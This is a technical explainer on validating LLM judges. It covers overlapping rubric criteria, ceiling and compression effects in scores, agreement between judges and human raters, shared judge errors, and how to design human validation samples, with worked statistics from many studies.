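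A team that wants to keep many criteria can instead reduce the overlap between them. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) starts with criteria that a language model writes after seeing eight sample answers. If more than two of the answers satisfy a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. The method then drops criteria that favour a weaker model's answers or repeat other criteria. The average rubric grows from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

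Finally, they choose weights that allow for the remaining correlations, a technique called whitening:

weights = (covariance matrix of the criteria)^(−1/2) × (a column of 1s)

Suppose two of three criteria correlate at .9, the third is unrelated to them, and all have a variance of 1. Equal weighting gives the two near-duplicates 67% of the total weight. Whitening gives the criteria weights of 0.73, 0.73 and 1, which reduces the duplicates' share to 59%. Whitening can't help a rubric whose criteria all correlate equally, because it leaves their weights equal.

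With GPT-4o as the judge, whitening raised accuracy over equal weights from 70.0% to 73.3% on JudgeBench and from 71.2% to 73.7% on a set of human preferences. The second gain is much more certain, because it was measured on 10,200 pairs, while the first amounts to about 12 of 350. But both tests measured only how well the judge picked the better of two answers. When a rubric sets a pass mark, its weights should reflect how much each failure matters, and two serious failures should not count for less because they often occur together.

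Merging dimensions can also hide rare failures. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 replies are polite, clear and dangerously wrong, and that in the other 990 accuracy and tone rise and fall together. Those ten replies hardly affect the correlation, so one score would seem enough after PCA, but they are the replies the shop most needs to find. A dimension whose rare failures are serious should keep its own score or a pass/fail check, however strongly it correlates with the rest.

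## Ceiling effects: whether scores still tell outputs apart

A dimension can be separate from all the others and still be of little use if nearly every output gets the top score. This is called a ceiling effect. Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving What Matters*, found one while choosing a model to write summaries. They had a judge score five models on three public data sets. On a scale from 1 to 10, every model averaged at least 9.97 for avoiding invented content, so that score barely helped them choose.

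### Measuring the crowding

A histogram of each dimension's scores shows a ceiling effect at a glance. Suppose people and a judge score the accuracy of the same 100 replies from the online shop:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 10 | 25 | 35 | 25 | 3.65 | 1.11 |
| Judge | 0 | 2 | 5 | 13 | 80 | 4.71 | 0.65 |

The judge gives the maximum score 80% of the time, while people give it 25% of the time. The standard deviation is 0.65 for the judge's scores and 1.11 for the human scores, so the spread ratio (judge divided by human) is 0.59. A ratio near 1 doesn't prove that the judge can tell outputs apart, because random error also widens the spread.

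The slope of the judge's scores on the human scores shows how far the judge's score rises, on average, when the human score rises by one point:

slope = correlation × spread ratio

If the two sets of scores correlate at .60, the slope is .35, so a real difference of one point between two systems would appear as about a third of a point. The slope needs to be read with the spread ratio, because a slope of .40 could come from a judge that ranks outputs well (a correlation of .80) but uses half the human range, or from one that uses the full range but ranks outputs badly (a correlation of .40). Stretching the scale would help only the first judge.

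For a benchmark, the relevant figure is the share of score variance that comes from differences between systems. Anand measured 4.1% to 4.5% on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2 and 19.2% on Arena-Hard. The shares were lower on most item sets when only frontier models were compared. When the share is low, a single score is weak evidence of which system is better. A low share doesn't prove a ceiling effect, however, since the systems may be equally good or the items may vary a lot in difficulty.

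### How a narrow spread distorts other statistics

The same judge is less reliable when the outputs differ less in quality. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 2 and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1. The variances are then 4 and 1, so reliability is 4/(4 + 1), or .80. If the models improve until the weak outputs disappear and the standard deviation of true quality halves to 1, reliability falls to 1/(1 + 1), or .50, even though the judge's errors are the same size. The judge's correlation with true quality, which is the square root of reliability, falls from .89 to .71. Statisticians call this restriction of range. A study can also make a judge look more reliable by including some obviously bad outputs.

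A ceiling effect also creates ties. In the shop's table, the judge gave 80 replies the top score of 5, while people gave it to only 25. Even if the judge never scored a worse reply above a better one, its correlation with the human scores could not exceed .76. But repeated scoring would make the judge look better, because a judge that gives nearly everything a 5 will nearly always give the same score again.

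PCA becomes unstable because it standardizes each dimension. If every output gets the same score on a dimension, its standard deviation is zero and the calculation fails. If only a few outputs score below the maximum, the result depends on those few. Suppose that on each of two dimensions, 98 of 100 replies get a 5 and two get a 1. If the same two replies fail on both dimensions, the correlation is 1.00. If different replies fail, it is −.02. If one reply fails on both, it is .49. A team could therefore conclude from just two to four replies that the dimensions are identical or unrelated.

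### Finding the cause

Scores can crowd at the top because the outputs are all good, because the judge is lenient, or because the rubric's top level is too easy to reach. The histogram looks the same in each case. To find the cause, a team can score outputs that it knows to be worse:

1. Collect worse outputs, for example from a much weaker model or by damaging good ones. Include both large and small defects.
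2. Have two people who can't see the judge's scores confirm that each output is worse.
3. Mix them with the original outputs and have the judge score them all with the usual rubric.
4. Have people score the same outputs with the same rubric.

| Judge's scores for the worse outputs | Human scores for the worse outputs | Likely cause of the crowding |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly lower | Clearly lower | The original outputs are all good |
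| Still near the maximum | Clearly lower | The judge is lenient |
| Still near the maximum | Still near the maximum | The top level is too easy |

A judge may lower its score for a large defect, such as a wrong refund period, but not for a small one, such as a misleading sentence. If so, it can reject bad replies but can't rank good ones.

A test for ceiling effects also needs answers that are worse by the rubric's standard. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that two judges, Qwen 2.5 70B and Selene-1, gave average scores of 7 to 8 out of 10 even to answers that had lost a comparison. The judges may have been lenient, but an answer that loses to an excellent one can still deserve a 7.

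#### Good outputs: the multilingual study

Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, collected more than a million scores from four judges in 27 languages. Most of the texts were references written by people, such as professional translations, and average scores for translations and answers to questions exceeded 4.5 out of 5. To check the cause of this crowding, they had three of the judges also score real system outputs from AfroBench, a benchmark of African languages. These are the results for translation and summarization together:

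| Judge | Reference texts: mean (standard deviation) | System outputs: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | 4.35 (0.68) | 3.68 (1.41) |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.42 (0.61) | 3.35 (1.03) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4.31 (0.72) | 3.32 (1.18) |

The standard deviations grew by 64% to 107%. Mehrabi and colleagues conclude that the scores crowded together because of the texts they chose, not because the judge couldn't tell texts apart. They are probably right about the cause of the crowding. For translation, the judge's prompt seems to have included the reference beside the text to be scored, so the judge may have seen the same sentence twice, in which case a 5 would have been the correct score.

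The wider spread doesn't show that the lower scores were accurate, though. The two sets of texts also differ in their mix of languages, and judges may score less consistently in their weaker languages. On a separate set of machine translations, mostly in African languages, the judges' scores correlated with human ratings at only .22 to .46.

Low scores can also come from a poor match between judge and prompt. A fourth judge, Gemma 3 27B, scored much like the other judges with most prompts, but with the plainest prompt it gave human-written reference answers an average of only 2.29. A histogram of its scores with that prompt would have shown no ceiling effect, even though it was giving reference answers low scores.

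#### A lenient judge: the mathematics study

If several judges score the same outputs with the same rubric and only some judges' scores cluster near the top of the scale, the outputs can't fully explain the clustering. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared four judges in this way on 70 research-level mathematics problems. Each problem had one solution by an expert and nine by language models, of which four were correct and five were wrong. Every judge scored every solution from 1 to 10.

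OpenAI's open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, used most of the scale. The two Qwen 3 judges gave scores clustered near 10, especially the larger one. Half of the solutions were wrong, and the rubric reserved a 10 for a completely correct and rigorous solution, so the most likely cause is leniency in the Qwen judges.

The crowding harmed the rankings less than one might expect. Son and colleagues computed the AUC, which is the probability that a correct solution scores higher than a wrong one, counting ties as half. It was .69 and .66 for the Qwen judges and .71 and .69 for the GPT-OSS judges. But these figures use each solution's average score over 64 runs. A solution that gets a 10 in 60 runs and a 6 in the other four averages 9.75, so it still ranks below one that always gets a 10. With one run, the two would usually tie.

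A ceiling effect should be most harmful when a team wants to pick the best output. The solution that the Qwen judges ranked first was correct for 63% and 61% of problems, compared with 67% and 72% for the GPT-OSS judges. The gap is in the expected direction, but with 70 problems it could be due to chance, and the judges differ in mathematical ability as well as leniency.

#### An easy rubric: the lesson-design study

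The evidence for an overly easy rubric is more ambiguous. *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared three systems that write school lessons in mathematics and science. One used a single simple prompt, another passed the work through a chain of specialized AI agents, and the third had several agents discuss and revise one another's drafts. A judge scored 120 lessons on four criteria from an established rubric, with a maximum total of 11 points. All 120 lessons got the maximum on two of the criteria, active learning and alignment with the learning goals.

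Twenty teachers read lessons from all three systems. In their written comments, they called the discussion system's lessons creative and ready for the classroom, while they found the simple prompt's lessons incomplete and the chain's generic. Yet their rubric scores also crowded near the top and differed little:

| System | Teachers' average total (out of 11) |
|---|---|
| Discussion | 10.05 |
| Simple prompt | 9.55 |
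| Chain of agents | 9.05 |

The difference between the systems was statistically significant only for active learning. Wang and colleagues argue that the rubric misses what teachers value. People using the same rubric also gave high scores, so the rubric is a plausible cause of the high scores.

But the teachers' agreement on the scores was slightly worse than chance (Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters, was −.016), so their scores are weak evidence. Scores bunched closely together can themselves push kappa towards zero, as Mehrabi and colleagues found on their reference texts. The study also doesn't report how many teachers made each kind of comment, which weakens the comments as evidence.

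Missing criteria can't be the whole explanation. A second rubric had 17 criteria, including whether a lesson arouses interest and applies to real life, which are close to the qualities that the teachers praised. The same kind of judge still gave every system an average of 65.5 to 67.8, apparently out of 68. The judge may have been lenient, or the levels of both rubrics may have been too easy to reach. Wang and colleagues could have tested these possibilities by having the judge score some deliberately bad lessons too.

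### Compression without a ceiling

Judges can also cluster their scores in the middle or at the bottom of the scale, which a check of the share at the maximum won't detect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* gives an example from 258 essays by English learners, which two trained raters scored from 1 to 5 on six traits. In the human labels, 36.3% of the scores were 4 or 5. None of the five judges in the paper's main comparison gave a 4 or 5 more than 4.2% of the time.

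Regressing the judges' scores on the human labels gave slopes from .29, for one version of Jev (a classifier-like model that returns probabilities instead of text), to .44, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Regressing one human rater's scores on the other's gave a slope of .50, which is also below 1 because random disagreement flattens it.

As the paper points out, .50 is too low a benchmark, because the judges' target was the average of two ratings, which is less noisy than a single rating. If two ratings correlate at .50, half of a single rating's variance is error. Averaging two ratings halves that error, so a third human rater's expected slope is roughly .50/(.50 + .25), or about .67, ignoring the rounding of the labels. The judges' slopes were about 43% to 66% of that expected slope.

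Correcting a judge's severity doesn't correct compression. Adding one level to every score from the standard version of Jev raised its exact agreement with the labels from 13.4% to 50.4%. But except for scores already at the top of the scale, adding a constant leaves the slope unchanged, so the judge's scores for strong and weak essays would still be closer together than the raters' scores.

### Remedies

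Harder or better-chosen items are the natural remedy when the outputs are all good. To find such items, Anand had a judge that took no further part in the study score systems on candidate items, then kept those on which the scores differed most. In a pilot with 15 systems, this raised the variance between systems from 0.0027 to 0.6958, although the two sets also differed in size. In the main study, systems accounted for 16.6% of the variance on the selected items, about four times their share on MT-Bench but less than on Arena-Hard. Selection by a judge may favour items on which its biases separate the systems. If a judge prefers long answers, for example, it may select questions to which some systems write much longer answers than others. People should therefore score a sample of the selected items.

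Making the task harder can also spread the scores for the wrong reason. When Fahimi and colleagues asked for a 100-word summary of several documents at once, the average score for avoiding invented content fell by about five points. They attribute the fall to the judge, which seemed to treat omitted details as invented ones. The harder task removed the ceiling effect, but the model that broke the word limit most often got the highest overall score, so anyone who trusted the new ranking might have chosen the model that was worst at following instructions.

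A stricter top level is a sensible remedy for an easy rubric, but none of these studies changed only the top level and compared the results with human scores. Anand came closest by replacing a generic rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions. The systems' share of the variance rose from 4.8% to 8.4%, but the scale and the reference answers changed too. The Qwen judges' scores in mathematics show that a strict definition isn't enough when the judge is lenient. A strict definition can also push scores too low. The rubric for the learners' essays described level 5 as "native-like facility", which may be one reason the judges almost never used the upper levels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* proposes removing that phrase from the grammar scale and adding sample essays for each level, but does not test either change.

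Replacing scores with comparisons has the most evidence behind it, including the experiments on legal tasks and chatbot benchmarks described earlier. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) cites another case, in which comparing essays in pairs raised the weighted kappa of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from .02 to .63. That gain may overstate how much better the model told the essays apart, because weighted kappa also penalizes scores that are in the right order but too high or too low.

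Fahimi and colleagues tried a different replacement for overall scores. GPT-4.1 first lists the facts in the source and labels each one as a main point or a supporting detail. It then checks which of them each summary contains:

fact score = share of main facts kept × (1 − share of supporting facts kept)

A summary that keeps 8 of 10 main facts and leaves out 15 of 20 supporting facts scores .80 × .75, or .60. On a set of 445 contracts, the eight models' averages ranged from .16 to .50. The ordinary judge's averages for completeness ranged from .71 to .89, a spread about half as wide.

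The wider range added little information about which model was best. Both measures put the eight models in the same order, except that two tied on the fact score. Most of the extra spread came from one poor model, GPT-4o, and without it the fact scores ranged only from .39 to .50. On a set of screenshots, the two measures ranked the models differently, but Fahimi and colleagues had no human preferences to show which ranking was better. A new measure should therefore replace the old one only if it agrees better with people or more often gives the same ranking on fresh outputs.

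Sometimes scores crowded near the top are correct, and a better statistic is enough to tell systems apart. Suppose two systems each write 1,000 replies, and dangerous errors earn a 1 while everything else earns a 5. If one system makes 2 such errors and the other makes 10, their averages are almost identical, at 4.99 and 4.96. Counting the errors makes the difference clear. If the systems were equally safe, the 12 errors would split at least this unevenly only about 4% of the time.

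## Comparing judges with one another and with people

Stable, well-spread scores can still be wrong, and the most direct way to find out is to compare them with human scores. Comparing several judges with one another is cheaper than collecting human scores, but agreement doesn't show that the judges are right, because they may all be making the same mistake.

Suppose two panels of judges score the online shop's replies. In panel A, half the variance in each judge's scores comes from the replies' quality and half from noise specific to that judge. In panel B, only 10% comes from quality, while 40% comes from a preference for long replies that all the judges share and that is unrelated to quality. People also score the replies, and the variance in their scores splits the same way as in panel A.

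| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two judges | .50 | .50 |
| Correlation between two people | .50 | .50 |
| Correlation between a judge and a person | .50 | .22 |
| Correlation between the average of very many judges and real quality | 1.00 | .45 |

A team can tell which panel it has from the agreement between judges and people, but not from the agreement between judges, which is the same in both panels. Averaging the judges' scores can't remove a preference they all share, and comparing the scores with people's wouldn't reveal that preference if people shared it too.

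### Three agreements

For this reason, *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, by Mukherjee and colleagues at Microsoft Research, reports three agreements side by side: judge with judge, judge with person, and person with person. The study covers 42 judges, made up of 15 models and 27 versions of them with extra training or examples. Its main result, however, comes from only five: DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. They scored 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages, and three people scored the same answers. These are the average correlations:

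| Dimension | Judge–judge | Judge–person | Person–person | Judge–person ÷ person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | .356 | .207 | .357 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | .349 | .239 | .364 | 66% |
| Task quality | .530 | .418 | .474 | 88% |

On the first two dimensions, judges agreed with one another about as well as people did, but they agreed much less with people. Agreement among the five judges therefore doesn't show that they could replace the three people. The gap was much smaller for task quality, which measures whether an answer meets requirements that a reader can verify.

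Mukherjee and colleagues call both linguistic acceptability and hallucinations subjective dimensions. The label fits linguistic acceptability, which is how natural the language sounds to a native speaker, but whether an answer contains invented content is a question of fact. The study's prompt told judges to rely on general knowledge and not to browse, so they may have done badly on hallucinations because they had nothing to check the answers against.

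The three correlations can also be combined into an estimate of how well the judges' consensus matches the people's consensus:

consensus correlation = judge–person / √(judge–judge × person–person)

In panel B this gives .22/.50, or about .45, the same as the table's figure for a very large number of judges. For the real judges it gives .58 for linguistic acceptability, .67 for hallucinations and .83 for task quality. These estimates are only a rough guide because they assume that the judges are interchangeable and that whatever they don't share is noise.

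The gap between these correlations also varied by language. Averaged over the dimensions, the correlation between judges exceeded the correlation between judges and people by .227 in Bengali but only .005 in Telugu. Each language had only 60 to 300 answers, so some of that variation is probably chance.

### Matching the reference

Many studies compare a judge with the average of several people, then compare the result with how well two individual people agree. This favours the judge, because an average contains less noise than one person's scores. If k raters correlate with one another at c, averaging them changes their correlation with anyone else as follows:

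correlation with the average = correlation with one rater × √[k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)]

On task quality, a judge correlated with one person at .418, and people correlated with one another at .474. Comparing the judge with the average of three people's scores multiplies its correlation by √(3/1.948), or 1.24, which gives .519. Judges then seem to agree with people better than people agree with one another, but the increase comes entirely from the averaging.

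A matched comparison avoids this. Mukherjee and colleagues set aside one of the three people, average the other two people's scores, and compare both the judge and the person set aside with that average. They repeat this for each person. On task quality, the judges' correlation with this average is .49 and the people's is .55.

They report these results as angles. If each column of scores has its mean subtracted and becomes a vector with one coordinate per output, the correlation between two columns is the cosine of the angle between them:

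cos θ = |r|

An angle of 0° means perfect correlation, and 90° means none. The correlations of .49 and .55 correspond to 60.7° and 56.4°. For a single dimension, the angle therefore adds no information to the correlation. It is more useful for comparing tables with several dimensions, but those angles need a baseline too. Across all three dimensions, even the people were 74° to 78° from the average of their colleagues, while the judges were 84° to 89° from it.

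### What more judges and more training change

Averaging judges' scores helps. The table shows correlations, converted from the published angles, with the same two-person reference. The study had only three people per answer, so the last column is calculated with the averaging formula.

| Dimension | One judge | Five judges averaged | One person | Five people averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | .25 | .38 | .43 | .62 |
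| Hallucinations | .29 | .41 | .44 | .63 |
| Task quality | .49 | .63 | .55 | .73 |

Two judges were enough to match one person on task quality. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no number of similar judges would be enough on hallucinations or linguistic acceptability. Their extrapolation assumes that each extra judge reduces the angle about 60% as much as the one before, but gains from averaging shrink more slowly than that. By the averaging formula, eight or nine similar judges would match one person on hallucinations, and a very large panel would roughly match one person on linguistic acceptability.

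Their broader point still holds after this correction, because one person is a low standard for a panel. Five judges do much worse than five people on every dimension, and the gap is largest where the judges agree with one another but differ from people.

The study's second benchmark consists of medical advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Training three open models on 5,683 human scores, and then on human preferences between pairs of answers, raised their spread ratio from 0.32 to 1.08, so they used about as much of the scale as people did. Their average correlation with the human scores rose only from .08 to .13. Most of the change in their scores either exaggerated their old rankings or was unrelated to the human scores.

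Examples in the prompt did at least as well. Showing one of these models, Sarvam-M, up to three human-scored answers raised its correlation from .106 to .184 without training. The best version that combined training with examples also reached .184. GPT-5.5 reached .123 without examples.

All these correlations are very low, but the judges may not be the only cause. The medical data don't record which of 15 people gave which score, so nobody can compute how well they agreed with one another. If they hardly agreed, no judge could have correlated strongly with their scores.

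### Errors that different judges share

Choosing judges from different companies may not prevent shared errors. On the medical benchmark, the three most similar pairs of judges each came from two different companies, and the closest pair was GPT-4o and a Qwen model.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, by Rao and Callison-Burch, who also built Autorubric, compares judges that differ more in design. It tests Jev and a similar model, Perplexity's Decider, against three LLM judges that reason before answering: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All five judges scored outputs from seven public benchmarks with human labels.

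The judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven of the study's data sets with graded scales. The gap was widest on HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot replies, where the average weighted kappa was .66 between judges (Jev and the three LLM judges) and .31 between judges and human labels.

To see whether the judges made the same mistakes, Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident wrong answers from each of those data sets, 84 in all. The three LLM judges gave 252 verdicts on these cases, and 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer.

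Two judges can make the same error without misreading an essay in the same way. If people give an essay a 4, for example, two strict judges may both give it a 3 simply because they are strict. To estimate how much repetition to expect anyway, the study measured how often each LLM judge gave the same wrong answer to other outputs with the same criterion and human label. At that rate, the judges would have repeated 50.3% of Jev's confident errors, but they repeated 96.0%. For the Decider's confident errors, the expected rate was 47.9% and the observed rate was 86.5%. More capable models from the same three companies repeated only slightly fewer of Jev's confident errors, at 94.8%.

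"Error" here means disagreement with the human label, and many of those labels were contested. Jev made 72 of its confident errors on outputs that several people had scored, and those people had disagreed with one another on 62 of them. The judges also read rubrics that the researchers had rewritten, while the human raters had followed each benchmark's original instructions. If a rewritten rubric left out a convention from those instructions, every judge would miss it in the same way, and improving the rubric might help more than adding another judge.

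Combining the judges did little to improve accuracy. A jury that took the median verdict was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge. Letting Jev or the Decider handle the cases it was confident about, and passing the rest to an LLM judge, often saved money. But with the three original LLM judges, this raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge of the same tier, even when the researchers chose the confidence cut-off on the test data.

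Shared errors can also go unnoticed when people check only the outputs on which judges disagree or are unsure, a common way to save human effort. The LLM judges repeated Jev's errors most often where Jev was most confident, so people need to check some outputs on which all the judges confidently agree.

### Questions the judge can't answer

Judges may make the same errors because they lack the same knowledge. If two judges don't know how to account for a lease, for example, both may accept the same plausible but wrong answer. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how much a judge's knowledge matters. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each answer as correct, incorrect or unsure.

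Five of the six models then served as judges. Since each had also answered the questions, the researchers could separate those it had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. The table gives Cohen's kappa with the human verdicts when the judge marked one answer at a time:

| Judge | Questions it got right: no reference | With human reference | Questions it got wrong: no reference | With human reference |
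|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .46 | .59 | .16 | .81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .61 | .73 | .13 | .69 |
| Phi-4 | .48 | .67 | .03 | .56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | .31 | .54 | .08 | .56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | .23 | .43 | .18 | .65 |

Without a reference, every judge agreed less with people on questions it had answered incorrectly than on those it had answered correctly, and on the former four of the five did little better than chance. Giving the judges a correct answer written by a person removed most of that weakness. The questions were the same with and without the reference, so their difficulty can't explain the improvement. With the reference, GPT-4o's kappa was .81 on questions it had answered incorrectly and .59 on those it had answered correctly. This difference doesn't show that it judges better when it doesn't know the answer, because the mix of correct and incorrect answers, which affects kappa, differs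 between the two groups of questions.

A judge's own answer is a poor substitute for a human reference. When GPT-4o had to pick the correct answer from a pair on questions it had got wrong, its kappa was .30 without a reference, .16 with its own wrong answer as the reference and .83 with a human reference.

The reference answer must be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' kappa averaged .69 when they were given human references, .61 with GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed were correct, .46 without a reference, and .21 with references that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Checking references matters in practice, as Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers supplied with MT-Bench had a wrong result or faulty reasoning.

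The people who marked the financial questions also saw the reference answers, and some of them may have written those answers. Part of the improvement could therefore come from judges and people comparing answers against the same text. If a reference was wrong, both would tend to make the same error, and their agreement would still rise.

All five judges date from 2024, and current models can answer many more financial questions. But the problem remains, because developers also use judges to evaluate new models on questions at the limit of what any model can do.

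Judges may also favour their own answers. In Krumdick and colleagues' data, judges on average accepted wrong answers more often when they had written them, and giving the judges a human reference narrowed the gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work.

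On the Indian medical questions, however, Mukherjee and colleagues found no sign that judges favoured answers from their own model family. It is still safer to keep a model off the panel that scores its own work, or at least to compare its scores for that work with human scores.

### Where judges come close to people

Judges often do well when there is an official answer to compare with. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, a judge's verdicts matched human verdicts on 88.3% of answers. The published table of verdicts gives a kappa of about .74, compared with .88 between the two people who marked the answers. Most of the disagreements arose because the judge was stricter. It rejected an answer that people accepted in 10.8% of cases, and accepted one that people rejected in 0.9%. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), which uses questions about the European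 Union's AI Act, reports that a human reviewer agreed with the judge on all 50 sampled verdicts. However, the judge had given conflicting verdicts on two of those answers, and agreement would have been 96% if the sample had included the other verdict on each. Because there was only one reviewer, these results can't be compared with agreement between people.

*LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exams, offers stronger evidence because it compares LLM judges and human experts with the same reference scores. Three legal experts scored 50 answers from 0 to 10. The researchers set each expert aside in turn and measured whether that expert or a panel of LLM judges came closer to the average of the other two. The panel came closer in all three cases. As in the ensemble results above, though, this compares an average of several judges with one person. The experts' weighted kappa with one another was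 also only .49, so outperforming a single expert is a modest standard.

Single judges can sometimes do as well as human raters. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, the judges' average agreement with the labels was higher than individual raters' agreement with their colleagues on four of the six data sets that allowed the comparison. The margins were only .03 to .07 in weighted kappa, and the judges were compared with an average that included one more person's rating than the average used for each rater. Judges can also outperform people who lack the relevant training, as GPT-4.1 narrowly outperformed nonexpert essay graders in RAND's study.

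Experts are harder for LLM judges to match. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), specialists chose the better of two answers about diet or mental health. They agreed with one another on 75% of choices about diet and 72% about mental health, while the judge agreed with them on 64% and 60%. That judge is old, but newer work also shows large gaps.

A judge has an advantage on factual questions only if it knows the facts or can look them up. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) found that five models from 2024 matched human scores best on conversation and worst on summaries of biomedical papers, where the correlation fell below .3. They attribute the low correlation to the factual knowledge that the biomedical summaries demanded.

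A judge may not agree with people even when they agree closely with one another. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of long financial tasks, the scores of human graders applying the rubric correlated with one another at .986. Even with the rubric, the judge's scores correlated with the experts' at only .627, compared with .204 without it.

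## Human ground truth: how to design the validation study

An LLM judge can pass or fail validation against human labels because of how the study was designed. The plan for *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), a study of AI-written humanitarian situation reports, required agreement of at least .7 with human labels but didn't name the statistic. All four judges reached .7 on percent agreement, but only one did on kappa. A team should therefore choose the statistic and the pass mark before seeing any results. The choice of raters, what they see and which outputs they score can matter just as much.

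### Who rates, and what they see

A qualified rater can tell when an output is wrong. The online shop needs raters who know its refund policy, and a benchmark of legal essays needs raters who notice a missing statute. Candidates can first score a few outputs with known faults, and those scores are better evidence of skill than a job title.

The raters and the judge also need the same rubric and the same background material. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, had models interpret excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Trained raters scored the interpretations for accuracy, nuance and coherence, while the judge used its hosting platform's ready-made measures, such as faithfulness and correctness. The judge's scores followed the broad differences between models but were often far from the human scores. Part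 of that gap may exist only because the raters and the judge used different criteria.

Raters should not see the judge's scores or reasons. In *MSI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of voice assistants in group conversations, raters read the judge's written evidence before they passed or failed each criterion. They agreed with the judge more (κ = .63) than with one another (.56). The evidence may have helped raters notice things they had missed, or it may have biased them toward the judge's view, and the data can't separate the two effects. The annotator for *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) also saw the judge's verdicts, so the paper treats the resulting kappa of .826 as an upper bound.

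Blinding can also fail after the scoring. For *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark of invented code libraries and functions, the researchers labelled 138 responses without seeing the judge's output. They then re-examined every disagreement with the judge and reported the judge's agreement with the revised labels (94%, κ = .91). A second look can correct real human mistakes. But because the researchers re-examined only the disagreements, agreement could rise but not fall, and any mistake that the person and the judge shared stayed in the data. It is fairer to report the initial blind agreement as the main result. A third person can then review the disagreements and a sample of the agreements, without knowing which label came from the judge.

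Knowing which model wrote an output can also influence raters, who may expect more from a famous model. The five experts who checked the judges in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* knew neither the judge's label nor which model had written the output. Blinding is especially useful when researchers rate outputs for their own paper, as they often do, because they know which result would help it.

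### Which outputs to score

A random sample may contain almost no bad responses. In one check for *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a study of models that predict high-stakes risks, the judge agreed with the authors on 102 of 105 responses. It called every response faithful, including the three inaccurate ones, so its kappa was zero. With only three bad responses, even catching all of them would have been weak evidence that the judge can detect such responses.

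*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem on a larger scale. A panel of LLMs checked pairs of English sentences in which one sentence is supposed to be more acceptable than the other. The panel agreed with the human majority on 94.9% of pairs, but it found only 11% of the pairs whose official label people rejected.

A team can avoid this by dividing the outputs into groups, called strata, and drawing at random from each one. The judge's score bands are useful strata because drawing from every band guarantees that the sample includes some low-scoring outputs. Teams can also group outputs by the system that wrote them or by the kind of task. Han and colleagues' 60 outputs included 12 from each of five models and covered short and long excerpts, complete and broken sentences, and all eight teachers. *Reducing Human Effort to Validate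 LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling* (Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues, 2026) proposes using strata to reduce the number of human labels needed when LLM judges decide whether search results are relevant. For comparing systems on the same prompts, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) adds that people should label the same prompts for every system.

A sample that contains extra bad outputs no longer resembles ordinary use, so each stratum's result needs a weight:

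overall agreement = sum over strata of (share of all outputs × agreement in the stratum)

The judge in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* had accepted 622 explanations and rejected 78. The annotator checked all 78 rejections and agreed with 87.2% of them, and checked 42 of the acceptances and agreed with all of them. Unweighted agreement was 91.7%. Weighting each group by its share of the judge's decisions gives .111 × .872 + .889 × 1.00, or 98.6%. The weighted figure is uncertain because nearly all the weight is on the acceptances, and the annotator checked only 42 of those. Finding no errors in 42 cases is compatible with a true error rate of almost 7%, which would lower weighted agreement to about 92%.

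*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial models, stratified its validation sample by whether two judges, DeepSeek and Claude, agreed. They gave different verdicts on 252 of 3,000 responses. An author blindly labelled all 252, plus 252 on which the judges agreed. DeepSeek matched the human label in about 60% of the first group, and its weighted agreement over all responses was 91.4%, which implies that it matched about 94% of the second group. An unweighted average over the 504 labels would have been about 77%.

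The second group was worth labelling because the judges agreed on so many responses that even a 6% error rate on those responses produced about three fifths of DeepSeek's disagreements with the human.

### Criteria drift and the separate test set

People often discover what they want from an output while grading it. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues called this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine software practitioners use EvalGen to check names that a language model had extracted from tweets. EvalGen proposes automatic checks and keeps those that best match the user's own "good" and "bad" grades.

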